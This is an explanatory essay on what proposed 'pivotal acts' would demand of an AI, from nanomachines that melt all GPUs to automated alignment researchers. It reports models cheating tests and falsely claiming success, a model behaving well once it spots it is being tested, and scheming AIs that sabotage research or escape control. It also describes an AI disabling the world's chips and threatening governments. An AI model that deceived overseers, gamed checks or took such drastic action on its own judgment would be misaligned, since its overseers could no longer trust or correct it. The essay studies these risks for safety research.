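# What Different AI-Enabled Pivotal Acts Would Require of an AI

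## What a pivotal act is and how its requirements are described

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects with artificial intelligence, rather than being one helpful input among many. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their overseers intend. Most people who use it expect advanced AI to destroy humanity unless someone prevents it. They ask what the first group to build a very powerful AI could do with it to stop later, less careful groups from causing that catastrophe. Their answers include disabling the hardware that AI runs on, having AI build trustworthy successors, emulating or enhancing human researchers, and halting AI development. These acts would require very different things of the AI.

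### A guarded definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their opposites are existential catastrophes, which make a large negative difference over the same span. At first the word "pivotal" covered both. Researchers then found that they lacked a clear term for the good events alone, so by late 2021 they had narrowed the word to good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability.

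It is unclear how many researchers the Arbital page was describing. One reader objected to its claims about what "researchers" do, suspecting that this meant about half a dozen people at MIRI. The term spread quickly after MIRI published a set of conversations from 2021, and Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. The AI Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts* page, where a newcomer might look next, is a stub.

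Arbital calls the definition "guarded", which means that readers should resist stretching it to cover work that affects the outcome only slightly, through a long chain of causes. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about driverless trucks and unemployment, a paper he knows he can finish. He can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link may hold, but truckers' jobs are only one of a great many influences on economic growth, so the paper's effect on the final outcome is negligible.

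Arbital also sorts examples:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Intelligence enhancement that makes the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones; a limited AI that can upload humans and run them at speeds closer to an AI's, prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising (perhaps only for a time), or produce nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
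| Borderline | A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies; gene therapy, in wide use, that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 |
| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market; driverless cars that cost professional drivers their livelihood; a very expensive gain of 5 IQ points that works unreliably on people who are already very smart |

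Intelligence enhancement appears in all three rows, which helps show where the line between them falls. Raising everyone's IQ to 120 would do far more for ordinary human welfare than producing a handful of people smarter than anyone now alive, but the second ranks higher, probably because those people might solve alignment problems that nobody can solve today.

An analogy with a card game shows why small gains don't meet the definition. Most cards in the deck are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs, and a few are aces, which represent superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a ruinous one. Dealing continues until an ace or another game-ending card comes up. A joker that prevented any ace from ever appearing would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though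 the dealing would continue. A card that added a single percentage point to even odds of a red ace would be well worth having, but it wouldn't count as pivotal, because the players would face the same game afterwards.

No number marks the boundary between those two cards, and raising humanity's odds of survival by one percentage point is worth more than almost anything in the table's bottom row. Arbital leaves such a gain out because people can't put solid numbers on the effect of each project, so they need a strict category to keep effort from drifting towards work that is merely comfortable. That is a sensible rule for choosing research projects, but it gives no reason to think that small gains don't add up. Forty cards worth one point each would move the odds from 50% to 90%.

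It is less clear whether delaying AI counts as a pivotal act. Raemon complained that people use the term for anything that delays AI by a few years or decades. A commenter on the post replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to use the time to achieve a lasting good outcome. If a second plan will succeed provided humanity survives six more years, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the work turns out to take.

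### The window

In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave his reason why anyone would want to do something so drastic. He gave it in the first of a series of written conversations with Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and the transcript appeared as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*.

Yudkowsky's argument starts at the point where developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind, and can scale it to dangerously superhuman levels. He thought that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for the next three months to two years, and all of them would choose not to scale it that far. After that, too many actors would have code that would destroy the world if anyone turned up its intelligence. One of the first actors would have to use its AGI to prevent this within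 that window. If people could prevent it without AGI, they could start today, but Yudkowsky knew of no way to do so. He therefore wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that was still powerful enough to "flip the gameboard".

The two figures are his judgement, and he offered no calculation for them. He mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world, but allowed that reality might surprise him. Ngo was quite unsure about both the geopolitics and the timing. He agreed to argue within the pivotal-act framing but said that it "builds in doom by default".

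A commenter under Raemon's post went further and proposed dropping the term "pivotal act" altogether, arguing that it artificially separates heroic deeds from all other actions and then leads people to think up heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep a failure from spreading, rather than with one strong intervention. The commenter also expected market forces to pull developers towards some parts of alignment, because aligned systems perform better, but did not claim that this would be enough. The commenter challenged others to give examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

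Defenders of the term were not persuaded. One replied that AGI has no close precedent, so the absence of past pivotal acts tells us little. People also cannot use a rule of thumb about complex systems to recognize an exception to it. Another participant, who was unsure about the whole approach, thought that people who reject it should stop using the term rather than weaken its meaning. This participant added that many vague plans sound helpful but would never end the danger.

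Much of this dispute depends on the length of the window. Three months leave little room for small gains to accumulate. Over a decade or more they might, and the same result could then come from what Andrew Critch calls a pivotal process, in which many actors take many steps. Soares reached a similar conclusion at the end of a later conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts*. He saw two main disagreements, one over whether AI systems will acquire a deep generality that takes them quickly from harmless to frightening, and the other over how easily people could end the period of acute risk through politics or with harmless AI alone. The argument over the word doesn't settle what an AI would have to be able to do to carry out a given task, a question that applies to modest measures as well as heroic ones.

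### Capability and alignment requirements

An act's capability requirement is what the AI must be able to do for the act to succeed. Its alignment requirement is how much of the AI's aims and restraint must be right for the act to succeed without disaster. Writers often combine the two under words like "difficulty", but the ranking of acts can change when the two are considered separately.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is an AGI building self-replicating nanosystems (machines on a molecular scale) and using them to melt all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He offered it as an illustration because it had about the right level of power. In the same message, he told Ngo that it was not the easiest act to align, since the machines would operate in the open world, where the AI would have to handle a great many complicated details as its makers wished. He had another act in mind,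 which he did not name, and he considered it more alignable. If he was right about that, two acts can both be powerful enough and still differ widely in how much of the AI's motivation has to be right.

The capability and alignment requirements are easier to separate in an imaginary case. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. The AI would need somewhat more mathematical ability than any human. Yet Yudkowsky thought that a shallow system might manage it by memorising huge numbers of patterns from self-play and searching very deeply, without understanding much else. The task would then require superhuman capability in one narrow field but fairly little alignment. He thought real candidates were very different, because an AI would need to be noticeably better than humans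 at nanoengineering to carry out a large enough act. That was why he was not gathering the smartest people he could find to do it themselves.

Greater capability can also raise the standard of alignment required. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its thinking on killing its operators is lethal. A weaker system that divided its effort the same way might do no harm, because it could not work out how to kill them.

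### Five questions to ask of every act

The five questions below help compare pivotal acts. They organize the discussion and are not an established scale. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the subject of each question, but neither scored tasks this way. The first two questions mainly concern capability. Tasks that involve physical action or modelling people require more capability and more alignment. Tasks whose output humans can check require less alignment but just as much capability.

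1. What knowledge does the act need? Some acts might need only what is already in the scientific literature, and others need science that nobody has done. When Ngo asked what it would take to invent nanotechnology, Yudkowsky expected new equations or other new abstract concepts, and with them the ability to throw away old generalisations and work out which questions to ask. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, has neither the concepts nor the machinery to invent them, he said. Developers could not simply train a system on examples either, because real tests are expensive, simulation is impossibly expensive, and the examples are too few. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, though he expected people to find ever cleverer ways of getting more work out of narrow systems.

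2. How long must the AI work unaided? Researchers express this kind of ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Ngo imagined a system that does excellent experimental work over hours or days but, left running for a week or a month, forgets what it is doing. An act that people could cut into day-long pieces would be within its reach, and a month-long campaign would not. Yudkowsky counted a deliberate limit on an AI's attention span among the obvious precautions, without trusting it very far. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained with a window of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked at about 4,000.

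3. Must it act in the physical world? At one end is an AI that studies data from a particle collider which it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky granted that this is safer than active science, where the system has to plan experiments and so search for actions with particular effects, but he knew of no pivotal act that needs only the passive kind. At the other end are machines at large in the open air. Robot arms are not the test, however. If an AI designs a molecule, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes the sequence into an email.

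4. Must it model people? Persuading world leaders to restrict AI plainly requires this, and Yudkowsky called superhuman manipulation just about the worst domain to try to align. He thought that asking an AI to solve alignment would also call for a very detailed model of human psychology. Designing a molecular machine need not. Whether an AI able to design one would have learned to model people anyway is a separate matter from what the task demands.

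5. Can humans check the output? A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, whoever or whatever wrote it. Scientific results have to make sense to human judges, and judges can be wrong. Ngo spelled out the danger for plans: if training rewards a system for plans that people rate highly, it may learn to produce plans that get high ratings and not plans that are good. Arbital describes the safe extreme, a sealed AI that can output nothing except machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, with the proofs themselves thrown away after verification. Its operators would learn only that a given theorem is provable, and there is no obvious way to save the world with that.

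## Disabling the hardware that AI runs on

An AI that melted every GPU would be at the opposite extreme from the sealed theorem-prover. Its whole output would be physical changes across the planet that nobody could verify beforehand. Yudkowsky calls the act unrealistic, which is one reason he uses it as an example.

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that no act strong enough to count as pivotal lies inside the Overton window, the range of proposals considered respectable in politics. Anyone who names a serious candidate can therefore expect outrage. Yudkowsky names an act that he thinks would be needlessly hard to align an AI to perform, so he can tell indignant listeners that he doesn't plan to do it. He and Ngo can still use it to discuss how much power an act would need, but nobody else can examine the act he actually has in mind, which he says is also outside the window.

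Melting all GPUs once would not be pivotal, because factories would make more. Yudkowsky has described a fuller version in which the machines that melt the GPUs also prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development indefinitely. To do this, an AI would have to invent the machines, manufacture them, operate them in the open world, distinguish AI chips from everything else, stop the machines from doing more than they should, and prevent anyone from replacing the chips. The first two tasks mostly determine how capable the AI must be, and the other four mostly determine how well aligned it must be.

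### Inventing the machines

Ngo asked what people would know at the end if they invented this kind of nanotechnology themselves. He was thinking of cars, which have thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and he thought the deep principles of engines had mattered little to the people who built the early ones. Yudkowsky expected people to know something like the contents of *Nanosystems*, K. Eric Drexler's 1992 book on molecular machinery, "but, like, the real thing", with corrections wherever Drexler had guessed wrong, probably in many places. He also disagreed with Ngo about the history, arguing that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics to handle quantities of heat and their flow.

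People sometimes build a working machine before anyone has the theory behind it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine wasted most of its fuel, but it was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. An AI might likewise arrive at crude nanomachines by tinkering, but tinkering takes many trials, and Yudkowsky expected real tests in this field to be expensive.

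Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold does only a very small part of the work of inventing nanosystems. It solves a problem that biologists had already posed, and it learned from a large archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. An inventor of nanosystems would have no such archive. Ngo suggested that developers could train another narrow system to supply the missing simulations. Yudkowsky replied that this is circular, because the second system would need the same samples the first one lacked.

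His reply works against a simulator that learns entirely from examples, but it is weaker against one that calculates from known physics, which needs computing power rather than samples. Yudkowsky called simulation "impossibly expensive", but its price is falling. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a simulation that costs a thousand times too much today would become affordable in about 17 years. That could help science in general, but it is of little use to a developer with a window of two years at most.

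Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much planning discovery takes. Ngo said discovery might be effortful, with a scientist deliberately choosing and testing hypotheses in pursuit of a goal. Or it might depend on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with their effects on the world. If discovery depended on such flashes, an AI could supply them without being much of a planner, and the act would require less alignment. Yudkowsky said the first possibility was true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in the right places, and that past success and failure had trained them to look there.

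Ngo granted that this was probably right for human scientists, but argued that evolution has optimised humans very little for science. It has optimised them much more for sport, where a coach can tell a player what to practise but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuitions. Neither man had evidence that could settle the matter. Ngo became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. He also expected a longer wait for AGI, with more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. He wasn't sure how much of the argument's appeal came from a feeling that intelligence is magic.

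### Whether such machines are possible

*Nanosystems* is a work of theory. Drexler analysed machines with stiff, diamond-like parts, which other machines would assemble by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which promotes the idea, describes what it calls a "proposed" nanofactory that might fit on a desktop and turn natural gas or propane into large products with every atom in its place.

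The best-known sceptical review, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), is by a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. titotal reviewed the history of mechanosynthesis, the technical obstacles and the help that machine learning might soon give, and doubted that an AGI could invent the technology in a short time. titotal claimed no specific expertise in the topic but had asked Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. Some readers objected that the evidence did not bear on the real disagreement, which was about what a superhuman mind could do. titotal replied in the comments that the post was never an attempt to debunk AI risk as a whole. It examined one technology that Yudkowsky had proposed as a way for an AI to kill people. An AI would need the same technology to melt GPUs in the way he describes.

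The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley raised an older objection, from chemistry, in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that pushing a molecule into place does not make it react as intended, because a large and intricate group of other atoms, much like an enzyme, has to surround the reaction and control it. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, applies this objection to Yudkowsky's machines. Drexler replied to Smalley that cells already build proteins by bringing reactive parts together in a controlled order, and that his designs would also control where molecules meet.

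Accuracy is another difficulty. One critic recalled that Drexler's calculations call for systems of about 10^15 atoms. If a builder misplaced only one atom in a trillion, such a system would still contain about a thousand errors. The critic also recalled that laboratory attempts had been failing for more than 80% of atoms since the 1990s, but that figure was given from memory in a forum comment and is not a reliable measurement.

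Few of these arguments show that self-replicating molecular machines are impossible, and every living cell is one. Some sceptics think biology offers the better route, since cells exploit the constant jostling of molecules in water instead of fighting it. Yudkowsky's proposal also doesn't depend on Drexler being right about the details, because Yudkowsky expected many corrections. The sceptics have a stronger case about speed. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, another forum post, argues that even a superintelligence would need to do focused physical research, which today would require leading human-run laboratories. This research would give people many chances to notice something wrong, which would make the AI easier to supervise. It would also probably take longer than the three months to two years that Yudkowsky allowed.

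### Melting the chips and nothing else

If the AI has working machines, it must still send them across the whole surface of the Earth, past people, bacteria and power lines, to find the chips. Yudkowsky's standard for collateral damage is very permissive. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed some "pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in reducing the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. The machines could therefore make terrible mistakes and still meet his standard, though few governments would accept it.

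The word "GPU" is already a poor description of the target. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for a little over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Much of the rest came from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same work but are not GPUs. Ordinary processors can do some of this work more slowly, and people can link many small computers over the internet. Chip designers would also study what the machines attack and try to design hardware that the machines would not target. Any fixed description of a GPU would soon be out of date, so the AI would have to act on the purpose behind the instruction.

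If the target were all AI hardware, melting it would wreck a great deal that has no direct connection with dangerous AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies used the rest for things such as recommending videos, running smaller language models and biological research. Destroying more kinds of computer would damage more of the economy.

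Some chips are also hard to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. An AI that relied on sales records and published addresses to find chips would miss the smuggled ones.

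Stopping is also difficult. Machines that copy themselves need a limit on how far they spread, but if they all switch off after one pass, people can build new chips. To prevent this, some machines must stay active for years and keep making correct judgements about hardware that did not exist when the AI designed them. The developers would also have destroyed an enormous amount of other people's property, and a government might well arrest them and seize the AI. Yudkowsky answers that an AI able to melt every GPU safely could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. That might protect the developers, but only by giving them something close to power over every government. He admits that he does not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even with the alignment problem solved.

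### How quickly the chips would come back

If the machines destroyed every AI chip once and then stopped, the delay would depend on how fast factories make chips compared with how many already exist. Let f be the computing power that chipmakers sell per year just before the destruction, and let sales grow exponentially at rate g. If sales have long grown at that rate and few chips have been retired, past sales add up to a stock S = f/g.

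If the factories survive and their output keeps growing at the same rate, after t years they will have produced S × (e^(gt) − 1). This equals the old stock, S, when e^(gt) = 2, so the recovery time T is ln 2 / g, which is also the time sales take to double.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. That makes g equal to ln 2.5, or about 0.92, and T about nine months.

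Actual sales fit the formula well. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of December. That is about 4 million in the last quarter, and the formula gives 4.1 million. If someone had destroyed all 20 million on the last day of 2025, factories on the same trend would have made about 5.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, 6.5 million in the second and 8.1 million in the third, for a total of 19.8 million by the end of September.

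These estimates are rough, since most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about two. But T depends only on growth, so it would not change if every figure were too high by the same proportion. Growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant. Even if sales stayed flat from the day of the attack, the old stock would return in 1/g, or about 13 months.

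The nine-month lag would shrink over time, because the hardware lost in the attack would be a smaller and smaller part of the total stock the world would otherwise have had. A year after the attack, the stock would be 60% of what it would otherwise have been, a level the world would have reached 6.7 months earlier without the attack. After two years, the stock would be at 84% and the lag would be a little over two months. After three years, the lag would be less than a month.

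The nine-month figure also depends on the data centres surviving with their power and cooling intact. Developers need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to Epoch AI. Even with the buildings in place, new chips may take another quarter or two to go into service.

Losing the factories would make a much bigger difference, because no other supply chain of similar size is ready to take over. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the specialised memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

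Suppose that production stops for R years, then resumes at a fraction p of its old level and grows at the old rate, g. The stock regains its old size after R + ln(1 + 1/p) / g years. Nobody knows what R would be. TSMC took roughly three and a half years to bring its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production, and it had its own engineers and ASML's machines. The table uses that figure for two of its cases. The ten-year halt in the last row is only an assumption about what might happen if the toolmakers were lost as well.

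| What happens to production | Halt | Level when it resumes | Old stock returns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories survive and keep growing | None | 100% | 9 months |
| Factories survive, sales stay flat | None | 100% | 13 months |
| Factories lost | 3.5 years | 100% | 4.3 years |
| Factories lost | 3.5 years | 10% | 6.1 years |
| Factories and toolmakers lost | 10 years | 10% | 12.6 years |

Only the last three rows show delays similar to those that defenders of a pivotal pause have in mind, such as six years to complete a second plan. The delay to AI itself would probably be shorter than these rows show, since researchers could keep improving their algorithms and get more out of the same number of chips. An AI that melts GPUs therefore has to suppress chip production for years, which is harder than melting the existing stock.

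### Sabotage by states

A state could damage AI hardware without nanotechnology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference to strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none gains much by racing ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

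Sabotage by a state doesn't require superhuman AI, so it demands almost nothing of an AI's capability or alignment. The state itself needs spies good enough to learn what a rival is building, the means to damage it, and a threat that the rival believes. It only has to disable the project that worries it, not the world's chips, and it can strike again when the rival rebuilds. The nine-month recovery is therefore less of a problem for sabotage than for a single worldwide attack.

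Deterrence restrains rivals only while the threat lasts, and a state that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one could start a war over it. Deterrence also does not stop the state making the threat from building dangerous AI itself, unless its rivals can threaten it in return. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he knew of no act that would save the world without superintelligence, and deterrence alone is not a counterexample. It can delay the danger while states negotiate something more lasting, such as an enforceable treaty.

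AI could still make sabotage easier, and its ability to attack software has advanced quickly. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved that level for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

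An AI that could break into well-defended systems would still need to do much more to stop AI development. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but the enrichment programme continued. A pivotal act would have to affect nearly every AI developer at once, including those that keep offline copies of their work. If it damaged only software and data, the chips would survive, and developers with good backups could have them running again in much less than nine months.

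## Having AI build aligned successors

Damaging chips or code only buys time, and somebody would still have to use that time to make powerful AI safe. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo wanted to discuss a pivotal act that would give this job to AI, by having it "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". If this worked, it would lead to aligned successors, which are more capable AI systems, built largely by earlier ones, that still do what their overseers intend.

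Yudkowsky thought this task was needlessly dangerous. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail", and he considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He concluded that anyone who could align an AI well enough for this work should first use it for some other pivotal act that needs less alignment.

Ngo replied that alignment research means solving intellectual problems, which he thought was less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. He thought a system trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, so it could understand the world better than humans do while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky rejected the distinction because every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task. He thought the danger came from a powerful mind thinking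 about subjects that make harmful strategies easy to find once it understands them. He expected any workable first solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from such subjects.

Alignment research makes it hard to keep an AI away from dangerous subjects. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) concedes that it involves more of these subjects than most sciences, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. He still thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because any AI trained on ordinary internet text has already been exposed to all of them.

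AI companies have since made part of this dispute less relevant. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* stated that leading AI models were already contributing to the development of their successors. Not using AI for alignment research would therefore no longer keep it away from AI code. But Yudkowsky was worried about much stronger systems, and current ones don't show whether he was right about those.

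### The next system and every later one

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, argued that humans did not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They only needed to build a "minimal viable product", the simplest system that would do the job, which he thought was an automated researcher that speeds up further alignment work. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. Humans would focus on evaluating its ideas, which Leike claimed is much easier than coming up with them. But he warned that a very similar system might speed up AI progress in general even more than it sped up alignment.

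OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023. The AXRP podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that planned to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, all within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

Carlsmith's standard is an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would meet the standard and a weaker AI probably would too. He also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of research at this level. If so, AI will be able to do the research by the time it can escape control, and the harder problem will be getting it to do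 the research honestly and well.

Aligning the next system is a much smaller job than solving alignment for all systems. If a successor is only slightly stronger than its predecessor, researchers can start from methods that worked on the predecessor and test them on the new system. A general solution has to work for systems that nobody has built, including some that could pass every test now in use despite being misaligned. Leike's plan is to repeat the smaller job, with each generation helping to align the next.

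An aligned successor alone would not make the act pivotal, because a careless rival could still build a dangerous system a year later. To end the danger, the successors would have to produce alignment methods that every developer adopts, or protect the world against AI built without those methods. Carlsmith also doesn't think automated research removes the need to hold back AI development, because even fast researchers can run out of time.

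### Which parts humans can check

Alignment research includes running experiments, finding new concepts, judging whether a proposed solution works, and training the successor. Humans can check some of this work far better than the rest.

Experiments are the easiest part. An AI writes code, trains a model and reports a measurement, and a human can rerun the code. Carlsmith calls the simplest cases "number go up", since the only question is whether a score improved. He compares most other experimental work on alignment to biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling strong research from weak. This work also has some advantages over those fields, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

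Small decisions can still spoil an experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that writes a test for hidden disloyalty and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name, realise it is being tested and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

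New concepts are easy to check if they lead to predictions. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test it with measurements and mathematics. Some ideas about alignment, such as a theory of what makes a mind an agent, may not be testable before developers have to rely on them. People can then judge them only by thinking and arguing, and Carlsmith notes that philosophy and futurism have a much weaker record than the experimental sciences. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists could not decide in ten years whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Judging an AI's arguments could be harder, since both men were honest humans and an AI might be dishonest. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require a good deal of this untestable work, but is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated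 alignment researcher does not.

Judging whether a solution works is harder still. Developers cannot test a superintelligence by giving it a real opportunity to seize power, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on small models that they have deliberately made disloyal, and probes of a model's internal states. Someone must then decide how much these results reveal about the superintelligence itself. Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

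They compare it with physics in the 19th century, when most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. But a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe might be discovered only after its developers have released it.

Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than invention is therefore convincing for experiments but doubtful for the final verdict. AI might help people reach that verdict, for instance by splitting a question into smaller ones or debating it in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could assess new research in string theory this way, even with AI systems arguing both sides for them. He suggests first automating experimental research, then using it to learn which kinds of assistance improve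 human judgement. Researchers could, for example, plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which method helps people find them.

Humans can partly check the successor's training. They can inspect the training data and test how the finished model behaves. But they can't yet read a model's aims from the billions of numbers that make it up, so they again have to judge how far good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations they can't test.

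### Honest errors and sabotage

A loyal AI could still produce misleading research. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which teaches them to avoid only the mistakes that humans notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People catch many crude errors like these fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as AI systems take on work that is harder to verify.

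An AI that schemes, meaning it secretly and strategically pursues its own aims, would be worse. It might sabotage its research, or withhold good ideas while appearing to try. Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful work despite this risk. The first capable AI researchers might not be schemers at all, and he thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were. Developers might detect scheming and train it away. As a frightening last resort, they might use AIs they suspect of scheming, but only for work they can check very thoroughly.

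Some parts of the job therefore require less alignment than others. Developers could get sound experiments from an AI they don't trust if they isolate it and check all its work. But they can't safely rely on the same AI to judge whether its successor is trustworthy, because nobody could check the answer independently. Yudkowsky's objection applies best to that judgment and to any research whose conclusions humans have to take on trust.

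### What automated researchers did in 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have published several experiments in which AI does alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models to reduce specific faults, such as political bias, with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it, which closely resembles the handover to a stronger successor.

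A method for solving that problem scores 0% if the strong model ends up no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. According to a web summary of the study, *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days for about $18,000, while two human experts had reached 23% in seven days.

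Anthropic followed in August with a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and making claims that a source does not support. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other four researchers could learn from it.

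The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them got zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

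For each of the ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. The humans submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for humans.

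These numbers exaggerate the AI's advantage. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The automated researchers did equally well with and without a human idea to start from, in 30 runs of each kind, and this may be the more useful finding. They apparently didn't need human direction once the problem was well defined, but humans had defined it by choosing the faults, selecting the tests and building the scoring system.

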